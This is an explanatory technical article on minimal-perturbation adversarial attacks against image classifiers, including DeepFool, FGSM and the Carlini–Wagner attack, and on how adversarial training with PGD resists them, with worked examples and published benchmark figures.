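# Minimal-perturbation adversarial attacks on image classifiers and how adversarial training withstands them

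## How far an image is from another label (2013 to 2014)

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make such a network return a different label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, the change is a perturbation, and a procedure for finding one is an attack. Some attacks search for any change that works within a set limit. Minimal-perturbation attacks search for the smallest change that works, so they also measure how far each image is from the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. Researchers use that distance to judge defences such as adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images.

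Most of the measurements come from three datasets. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The nearest image with another label

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. An MNIST image has 784 of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, because each of its 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. If every value runs from 0 to 1, an image x with d values is a point in the box [0,1]^d. The classifier computes a score f_k(x) for each class k and returns the class with the highest score:

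label(x) = argmax_k f_k(x)

The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores tie. For an image whose correct class is y, the difference f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x) is positive when the classifier is right, zero on the boundary and negative when the classifier is wrong. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, use this difference as a loss that an optimiser can lower step by step until the label is wrong.

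The minimal perturbation is the solution of

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to argmax_k f_k(x+δ) ≠ y and x+δ ∈ [0,1]^d

where ‖δ‖_p is the size of the perturbation δ. The last condition keeps the result a valid image, with no value below black or above full intensity. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, call the length of the solution the robustness of the classifier at x. They compare the new label with the network's own first answer. Other papers compare it with the true label, and then an image that the network already gets wrong has distance zero.

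This version is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular label t, so the condition becomes argmax_k f_k(x+δ) = t. The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances over all wrong classes, so a thorough but slow way to estimate it is to attack toward each wrong class in turn and keep the closest result. On ImageNet that takes 999 runs per image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, sampled 100 target classes instead.

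### Four measures of size

The distance from an image to another label depends on how one measures the perturbation δ. For example, δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) has an ℓ0 size of 2, the number of changed entries. Its ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. Its ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change, 0.4. Each pixel in a colour image has three entries, so the ℓ0 size can count either entries or pixels, and Carlini and Wagner count pixels.

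In high dimensions, the four measures can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Suppose an attack changes every one of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files. The perturbation's ℓ∞ size is 8/255, about 0.031, and its ℓ2 size is √3072 × 8/255, about 1.74. The table compares these sizes with the perturbation budgets that benchmarks usually use to test CIFAR-10 models, as listed in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026).

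| Norm | δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | All 3,072 values moved by 8/255 | Usual CIFAR-10 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 2 | 3,072 | no standard |
| ℓ1 | 0.7 | 96.4 | 12 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 0.031 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |

A perturbation that just fits the ℓ∞ budget can therefore be three and a half times as long as the ℓ2 budget allows. Conversely, an attacker who uses the whole ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on a single value changes that value by half its range, which is sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. So a model can do well under one budget and badly under the other. For ImageNet, the usual budgets are 40 in ℓ1, 3.0 in ℓ2 and 4/255 in ℓ∞.

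Some papers divide the ℓ2 length by √d, which gives the root-mean-square change per value. Others square it and divide by d, or divide it by the ℓ2 length of the image itself. The 1.74 above becomes 0.031 in the first unit and 0.00098 in the second, so results from papers that use different units must be converted before they can be compared.

None of the norms matches human perception, as Carlini and Wagner concede. A person can't see a one-pixel shift of the whole picture, but the shift is very large in ℓ2. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues defend the norms because they are precise enough for principled work and because a model that fails against small ℓp perturbations will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. Robustness to small ℓp perturbations does not guarantee robustness to a realistic attacker.

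### A budget or a distance

The alternative to looking for the smallest change is to fix a budget ε and do as much damage as possible inside it:

maximise L(f(x+δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

where L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong. This formulation is as old as the other. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper from 2013 that they posted online four years later, set a maximum distance and pushed the classifier's output as far as they could within it. They thought a sample that only just crosses the boundary made a poor attack, because the defender can undo it by shifting the decision threshold slightly. For an intruder trying to get a malicious file past a filter that is a fair point. It has less force when the aim is to find out where the boundary is.

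For measurement the distance is more informative. The usual yardstick is robust accuracy, the share of test images that stay correctly classified under every perturbation of size at most ε. If d(x) is the smallest perturbation that changes the label of image x, and zero for images that the classifier gets wrong from the start, then

robust accuracy at ε = share of test images with d(x) > ε

Suppose a minimal-perturbation attack returns distances of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4 for five images. Accuracy is 80% without an attack, 60% at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.5, 20% at ε = 1, and zero from ε = 1.4 onward. One run per image gives the whole robustness curve, so checking another budget requires no further runs. Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors describe this procedure as sorting the distances and then sweeping a threshold across them. A fixed-budget attack gives only one point of the curve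 per run, unless the tester runs it inside a binary search over ε for each image.

The whole curve matters because the curves of different classifiers can cross. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers, where the one that is more accurate on clean images is weaker under attack. Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of real defences also changes with the attack budget. When they moved the ℓ2 budget from its usual value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places.

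Minimum-norm attacks have a harder search problem than fixed-budget attacks. A fixed-budget attack only has to make the classifier wrong somewhere inside the limit, whereas a minimum-norm attack, as *AttackBench* (2024) points out, has to find a wrong label and also shrink the perturbation. No practical attack solves this problem exactly. If an attack returns a perturbation of length 0.6, that proves an adversarial example exists at that distance, but a closer one may exist. Every distance found by an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true distance. As a result, every measured robustness curve lies on or above the true curve, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Testers can tighten the bound by running several attacks and keeping the shortest result for each image, but only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound.

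In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far an attack's upper bound lies above the true minimum distance, using an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They found the true minimum by binary search with a verifier, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one. A strong gradient attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average in ℓ∞. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30 or 40% shorter than the attack's distance, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. The verification problem is NP-complete, and the verifier finished on only 38 of the 90 cases for the ordinary network in ℓ∞, so the 12% figure can't be assumed to hold for ImageNet models. For larger networks, the evidence comes from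 comparing attacks with one another. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimated the distance.

### What the attacker can see

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they need. A white-box attacker has the network itself and can compute gradients. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

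A score-based attacker submits images and sees the scores or probabilities the classifier returns. The attacker can still estimate a gradient by changing each input value slightly and measuring how the scores change, but doing this one value at a time takes 3,072 extra queries per gradient. In a decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the final label. Small steps change that label only at the decision boundary, so elsewhere they don't show the attacker which direction to move.

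An attacker who cannot query the target can train a surrogate (a substitute classifier) on similar data, attack it, and hope that the resulting image also fools the target. Biggio and Roli object to describing this attacker as having "zero knowledge", because anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what sort of pictures it learned from.

Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors want defenders to assume the white-box case, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. This follows the rule in cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the design secret. A model that withstands these attackers also withstands those who know less. Attacks with less access are still useful for testing, because a defence may contain a step with no useful derivative, which makes gradient attacks fail even though the decision boundary is as close as before.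 This problem is called gradient masking. A label-only attack does not use the gradient, so if it finds adversarial examples where the white-box attack found none, the white-box result was probably wrong.

### The discovery and the first fast attack

Biggio and Roli trace research on fooling classifiers back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam message could get it past a linear filter. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, surprisingly showed that changes people could hardly see could fool the best image networks of the day.

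They posed the targeted ℓ2 problem and, since they could not solve it directly, replaced the hard condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x+δ, t) subject to x+δ ∈ [0,1]^d

The loss is small when the network is confident in the target label t, and the constant c sets how heavily distance is penalised. If c is too high, δ stays too short to change the label, and if it is too low, δ is longer than necessary. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and searched over c for a short perturbation that still changed the label. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it gives only an approximation. It is also slow, because each image requires a series of optimisations.

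The method worked on every image they tried. For two MNIST networks with two hidden layers, the root-mean-square changes needed to bring accuracy to zero averaged 0.058 and 0.065, or ℓ2 lengths of about 1.6 and 1.8. By comparison, Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors put the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image of a different digit at just under 9. On AlexNet, an ImageNet network, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 256-level pixel scale, and the network labelled every altered image in the paper's examples as an ostrich. Random noise was far less effective. MNIST digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 were barely readable but still got the right label about half the time.

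The examples also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two separate halves of MNIST and tested examples made for one network on the others. A network with a different architecture trained on the same half mislabelled 26.2% of them, and one trained on the other half mislabelled 5.9%. When they enlarged the perturbations to a root-mean-square size of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of that size. Attacks through a surrogate depend on this transfer, but minimal perturbations stop just past one network's boundary and often fall short of another's.

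Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in a linear score. Suppose the score is w·x and each of its n inputs can change by at most ε. The score shifts most when every input moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The shift is then εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights, so it grows with n even though the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. With 3,072 weights of size 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by 9.6. Random signs would typically move it by only about 0.17, because most of the contributions cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks share this weakness because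 their designers keep them close to linear to make them easy to train.

The argument leads straight to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss, θ the network's parameters and ∇_x J the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (a type of neural network then in common use) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On ImageNet, a step of 0.007 changed one network's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon".

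This supports the linear account, at least near an image, but gives little information about the distance to another label. Changing every value in an MNIST image by 0.25 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 7, about four times what Szegedy and colleagues needed, although on different networks. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find minimal perturbations. The smallest ε that changes the label can serve as a distance measure, but FGSM takes its direction from a single gradient at the original image, and that direction may be poor if the boundary is curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets, some images were still classified correctly after the FGSM step even when ε was very large.

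## DeepFool and the first minimal-perturbation measurements (2015 to 2017)

FGSM takes a single step, whose length the attacker has to choose beforehand. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, takes several steps. It computes a new gradient before each step and calculates the step's length from the classifier's scores. DeepFool was fast enough to provide the first distance measurements for ImageNet networks. A year later, Carlini and Wagner published a much slower attack that usually finds smaller perturbations.

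### Projecting onto a straight boundary

Suppose there are only two classes and one score f(x), which is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the score is affine, f(x) = w·x + b, the decision boundary is flat. The attacker wants the shortest perturbation r that reaches it:

w·(x + r) + b = 0, which means w·r = −f(x)

The size of w·r can't exceed ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, so r must have a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. It has exactly this length when it runs parallel to w:

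r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

This is the perpendicular from x to the boundary, and for an affine classifier it solves the problem exactly.

The boundary of a neural network is curved. DeepFool therefore replaces f near the current point x_i with its linear approximation and projects onto the boundary of that approximation:

r_i = −f(x_i)·∇f(x_i) / ‖∇f(x_i)‖₂², then x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i

DeepFool repeats this step until the label changes, and the perturbation is the sum of all the steps. With a single input variable, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli proved in *SuperDeepFool* (2023) that the steps converge to a point on the boundary if the boundary is close enough and the gradient neither gets too small nor changes too quickly. That point is not, in general, the nearest one on the boundary.

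### An example in two dimensions

The boundary of f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 is an ellipse around the origin, and the point (3, 1) lies outside it. At that point, f = 9 and the gradient (2x₁, 8x₂) is (6, 8), with a squared length of 100. DeepFool's first step from there is −0.09 × (6, 8) = (−0.54, −0.72).

| Step | Point | f |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 1) | 9 |
| 1 | (2.46, 0.28) | 2.37 |
| 2 | (2.062, 0.099) | 0.29 |
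| 3 | (1.994, 0.086) | 0.005 |
| 4 | (1.993, 0.085) | 0.000002 |

The run ends near (1.99, 0.09), at a distance of 1.36 from the start. The nearest point on the ellipse is (1.91, 0.30), at a distance of 1.30, so DeepFool's perturbation is about 5% too long.

The error arises because each step projects from the current point instead of the original input. Step 2 takes the shortest path to the linearised boundary from (2.46, 0.28), but the attacker wants the shortest path from (3, 1). The first step went too far down, and no later step moves back up. At the true nearest point, the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so the cosine of its angle with the gradient has an absolute value of 1. At the end of this run the cosine is 0.84, so the perturbation is more than 30 degrees from perpendicular.

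The example also shows why DeepFool needs a final correction. This f curves upward everywhere, so its linear approximation reaches zero too early and every step stops just outside the ellipse. The score approaches zero but never changes sign. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. This lengthens the perturbation to 1.39 and moves the end point to (1.97, 0.07), where f = −0.09 and the label has changed. A program that tests the scaled point after every step can stop after step 3.

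Starting inside the ellipse produces the opposite error. At (1, 0) the score is −3 and the gradient is (2, 0), so the first step is 1.5 long and ends at (2.5, 0), past the boundary at (2, 0). The label has changed, so DeepFool stops. The nearest boundary points, (1.33, 0.75) and (1.33, −0.75), are only 0.82 from the starting point.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found both errors in real networks. When they gradually shrank DeepFool's perturbations on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the share that still changed the label fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length, so many of the perturbations were longer than necessary. The cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small convolutional network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a larger residual network. DeepFool therefore finds a good direction on simple networks but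 a poor one on the deeper networks that researchers most want to measure. Two later attacks, FAB and SuperDeepFool, correct for this by bringing the original image back into the calculation.

### Several classes and other norms

With more than two classes, the image's current label a has a boundary with every other class k. DeepFool computes how far k trails a, and how that gap changes with the image:

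g_k = f_a(x_i) − f_k(x_i) and v_k = ∇f_k(x_i) − ∇f_a(x_i)

In the linear approximation the boundary with class k lies at a distance of g_k/‖v_k‖₂. DeepFool picks the class l for which this distance is smallest and takes the step

r_i = g_l·v_l / ‖v_l‖₂²

The class with the second-highest score isn't always the nearest. If "cat" leads "dog" by 1 with ‖v‖₂ = 1, and leads "truck" by 2 with ‖v‖₂ = 4, the boundary with "dog" is 1 away and the boundary with "truck" is 0.5 away, so DeepFool steps toward "truck". It chooses again at every step, so a run can start toward one class and finish in another. The procedure is still exact for an affine classifier, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it greedy for a network and say that it may miss the optimum.

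The rule also works for other norms. For a perturbation measured in ℓp, the distance to a linear boundary becomes g_k/‖v_k‖_q, where q = p/(p−1). For ℓ∞, q is 1 and the step is

r_i = (g_l / ‖v_l‖₁) · sign(v_l)

The ℓ∞ version of DeepFool moves every value by the same amount, as FGSM does, but it calculates that amount. In the example, the first ℓ∞ step from (3, 1) would move both coordinates by 9/(6 + 8), or about 0.64.

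None of these formulas keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, because the problem Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues posed does not require it. Getting a valid image therefore requires clipping the result, which can restore the original label.

### The 2015 measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues on six networks. They divided the ℓ2 length of each perturbation by the ℓ2 length of the image and averaged the result over the test images. The table gives these ratios, with the time needed to generate one adversarial example in brackets. They measured the MNIST and CIFAR-10 times on a 2015 laptop and the ImageNet times on a graphics card.

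| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | no result |
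| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | no result |

DeepFool found slightly to moderately smaller perturbations than L-BFGS in less than a thirtieth of the time, usually in fewer than three steps. The most striking result was on ImageNet, where a perturbation with about one five-hundredth of the image's norm was enough, on average, to change GoogLeNet's label.

The gap between FGSM and DeepFool is even larger, with FGSM's perturbations 5 times as large on the MNIST LeNet and 25 times as large on GoogLeNet, but the set-up exaggerates it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest ε at which FGSM made the network misclassify 90% of the images, then used it for every image, while DeepFool found a separate perturbation length for each. If ten images need ε values of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10, the 90% rule gives all ten a perturbation of 0.09, although a separate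 search for each image would give an average of 0.055.

Measuring perturbations in ℓ2 also puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because its perturbations have the largest ℓ2 norm that an ℓ∞ limit allows. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparison in ℓ∞, FGSM's perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's (0.26 against 0.10 on the MNIST LeNet, for example), even though the 90% rule still applied.

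Carlini and Wagner later gave FGSM a fairer test by searching for the smallest successful ε for each image. Against the easiest target class, FGSM needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.22 on MNIST and 0.015 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.13 and 0.0092 for their own iterative attack. The single gradient step's perturbations were therefore about 1.7 times as large on MNIST and 1.6 times as large on CIFAR-10, rather than five or 25 times.

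DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's original prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. GoogLeNet's average ratio of 0.0019 on ImageNet therefore includes the 31.3% of images it misclassified before any perturbation. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found on smaller datasets that misclassified images lie much closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones. If that also holds for ImageNet, the misclassified images lower GoogLeNet's average, and the network is somewhat more robust on the images it classified correctly than 0.0019 suggests.

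Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to measure the average distance to the decision boundary after every pass through the training data. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again. The distance rose in the first pass and then fell, even while the test error was still improving. This trend is reliable only if DeepFool's error stays about the same during training. The cosines on LeNet and ResNet-18 show that the error can differ greatly between networks, so some of the trend may come from the attack.

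### Carlini and Wagner's penalty method

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty approach of Szegedy and colleagues and improved each part of it. Their ℓ2 attack toward a target class t solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·g(x+δ), where g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The Z_i are the logits, the network's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. With κ = 0, the loss g is positive while any other class has a higher logit than the target class t, and zero otherwise, so pushing further into the target class does not reduce g. A larger κ makes the network more confident in the wrong label but requires a larger perturbation.

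Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses and found that the choice changed the average perturbation length by up to a factor of three. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did worst. They attributed this to its gradient, which averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to move the search away from the original image is then about half a million times too large near the boundary. The logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a loss based on them can use one value of c throughout.

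Here c multiplies the loss, whereas Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the distance by it, so the label now stays the same if c is too small. In the ellipse example, the attack starts from (3, 1) and minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·max(f(x+δ), 0). With c = 0.5, the minimum is at (2, 0.33), where f is still 0.44 and the label has not changed. From about c = 0.574 upward, the minimum is exactly at (1.91, 0.30), the nearest boundary point, which DeepFool missed. The penalty method finds this point because it always measures distance from the original point.

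On a neural network, a very large c makes the attack worse, because gradient descent at first lowers the loss regardless of the distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. The best value varies widely between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST alone.

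To keep pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner change variables. They write the altered image as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and let the optimiser adjust w. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, every pixel value stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is. Clipping after each step would be simpler, but it interferes with optimisers such as Adam, which build up momentum over many steps.

Image files also store each pixel value as one of only 256 levels, and rounding to these levels can undo the attack because its perturbations are so small. On CIFAR-10 their average ℓ2 length is 0.17, a root-mean-square change of 0.003 per value, which is less than the gap between two levels. When rounding undoes the attack, Carlini and Wagner repair the image by changing one pixel value at a time.

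The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions needed different methods. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats until the ℓ2 attack fails. For ℓ∞, a penalty on the norm itself acts only on the largest change, so the optimiser keeps switching between two nearly equal entries. The ℓ∞ version instead penalises every change above a threshold τ and lowers τ by 10% each time all the changes fit below it.

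The first major use of Carlini and Wagner's attack was against defensive distillation. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe this in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* as the leading defence of its time. The defender trains the network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100, then removes the division. The logits are then about 100 times larger than usual, and the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, an effect called gradient masking. Distillation had cut an earlier attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%, and Carlini and Wagner report that L-BFGS and DeepFool also failed for lack of a gradient. Their own attack uses the logits and succeeded on every image. They judged that distillation added almost no robustness, although the average ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 roughly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36.

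### How the two attacks compare

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported that DeepFool's perturbations were 1.5 to 5 times as long as those from their own attack. Rony and colleagues reran both attacks in 2018, as did Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues in 2023. The table shows the perturbations' ℓ2 lengths for networks without adversarial training, with means over successful attacks for 2016 and 2018 and medians for 2023.

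| Year | Network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Small network, MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | not given |
| 2016 | Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | not given |
| 2016 | Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | not given |
| 2018 | Small network, MNIST | 1.97 | 1.40 | 98 and 54,007 |
| 2018 | Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 25 and 36,009 |
| 2018 | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.13 | not given |
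| 2018 | Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.38 | 0.47 | 41 and 21,309 |
| 2023 | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 14 and 90,000 |
| 2023 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.21 | 23 and 82,667 |

By 2018, the fivefold gap on the small CIFAR-10 network had almost disappeared, and DeepFool did better on Inception v3. This is partly because the experiments differed. Carlini and Wagner attacked many target classes and kept the closest result, while Rony and colleagues ran a single untargeted attack, which is easier to compare with DeepFool but gives the penalty method fewer chances. The two groups also used different DeepFool code, which can matter a lot. *AttackBench*, a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, found programming problems that kept many of them from finding better solutions or from running at all.

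The type of network also matters. On WRN-28-10, DeepFool's perturbations were two to four times as long as Carlini and Wagner's in both later studies, as its poor cosine there would suggest. DeepFool also fails more often. In 2018 it found an adversarial example for only 75.4% of the MNIST images, so its average of 1.97 leaves out the hardest quarter. DeepFool can therefore give a quick upper bound on the distance, but a researcher who uses it to rank two networks may only be measuring which one has the straighter boundary.

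DeepFool's advantage is its speed. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) gives times for attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images using one graphics card. DeepFool took less than a minute and was the weakest attack in the comparison, while a long run of Carlini and Wagner's attack took 55 hours. In their original tests, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps each, or up to 200,000 steps per image. The gradient counts in the table favour DeepFool somewhat, because its rule requires a gradient for every class at every step. A count of 41 on ImageNet means the program either considered only a few classes or counted the gradients for all classes as one.

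Even this much computation does not guarantee the minimum. Carlini and colleagues checked Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack against a verifier and found that when the search missed the minimum for one target class, it often did so for others. A small first step toward the true solution was enough to correct the search, but random first steps made little difference. Random restarts, which Carlini and Wagner recommend for escaping local minima, may therefore help less than they hoped.

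A slow attack is practical for testing one finished network, but adversarial training needs new adversarial examples on every pass through the training images. At the 2018 rates, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 1.8 billion gradient computations with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.25 million with DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already used DeepFool to fine-tune networks in 2015.

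## Adversarial training and the choice of training examples (2014 onward)

Adversarial training puts attacked images, with their correct labels, into the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM examples in 2014. For each image x and its attacked copy x′, they lowered a weighted average of two losses:

α·L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·L(θ, x′, y)

Here θ denotes the network's weights and α the weight on the clean image. The outcome depends heavily on the choice of x′. It can be the most damaging image an attack finds within a fixed budget, or the nearest image the network mislabels, which DeepFool looks for.

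### The min-max problem

The most common version uses the most damaging image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x+δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the loss is close to zero even for the worst perturbation, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on those images. This guarantee holds only if the inner step really finds the worst perturbation, and no practical attack can promise that.

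For the inner step, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size η:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + η·sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) )

The projection Π takes any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original and puts it back at the limit.

On CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 8 levels on the 256-level pixel scale and seven steps of 2 levels. One training iteration goes as follows:

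1. Take a batch of images and shift every pixel value by a random amount of at most 8 levels.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the images, move every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and project. Do this seven times.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and use its gradient with respect to the weights to update the network once.

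Suppose a pixel value of 100 starts at 103 after the random shift. If its gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, 107 and then 109. The projection reduces this to 108, where it stays. The weights have changed by the next time the image comes up, so the program attacks it again from a new random start.

Step 3 treats the attacked image as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for continuously differentiable losses by showing that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid direction for lowering that maximum. Common networks don't meet this condition because they contain ReLU units, which are not differentiable at zero. PGD also finds the maximum only approximately. In practice, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

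Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD finds perturbations close to the worst possible by running it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist.

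Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the wide network got 87.3% of clean images right and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Small networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples.

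### Single-step training and gradient masking

Training on seven-step PGD examples takes eight backward passes per batch, including one for the weight update, compared with two for training on FGSM examples. A network trained on FGSM examples can score well against FGSM but fail badly against PGD. In *Blind Adversarial Training*, Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020) trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3. It classified 97.0% of images correctly under FGSM at a budget of 0.1 and 99.3% at 0.3, but only 0.6% under PGD at 0.3. The rise in accuracy under FGSM is a warning sign, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so true robust accuracy can't increase with it.

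FGSM takes a single step, so training on its examples penalises the loss only at the point that step reaches. The network can lower that loss by moving the decision boundary farther away, or by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the original image leads FGSM to an image the network classifies correctly. In the second case, adversarial examples still exist near the original image, and an attack such as PGD, which takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, finds them. When the perturbation budget is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, and single-step training works reasonably well.

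This failure can also appear suddenly partway through training, in what researchers call catastrophic overfitting, when accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero. *Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviews the remedies. A random start before the FGSM step helps, but not at larger budgets. GradAlign adds a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each image. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and no longer clips the result to the budget, and it matches GradAlign in a third of the time. Kim and colleagues instead check several points along the FGSM step and train on the nearest one that the network misclassifies, so training also corrects a network whose loss bends between the image and the end of the step.

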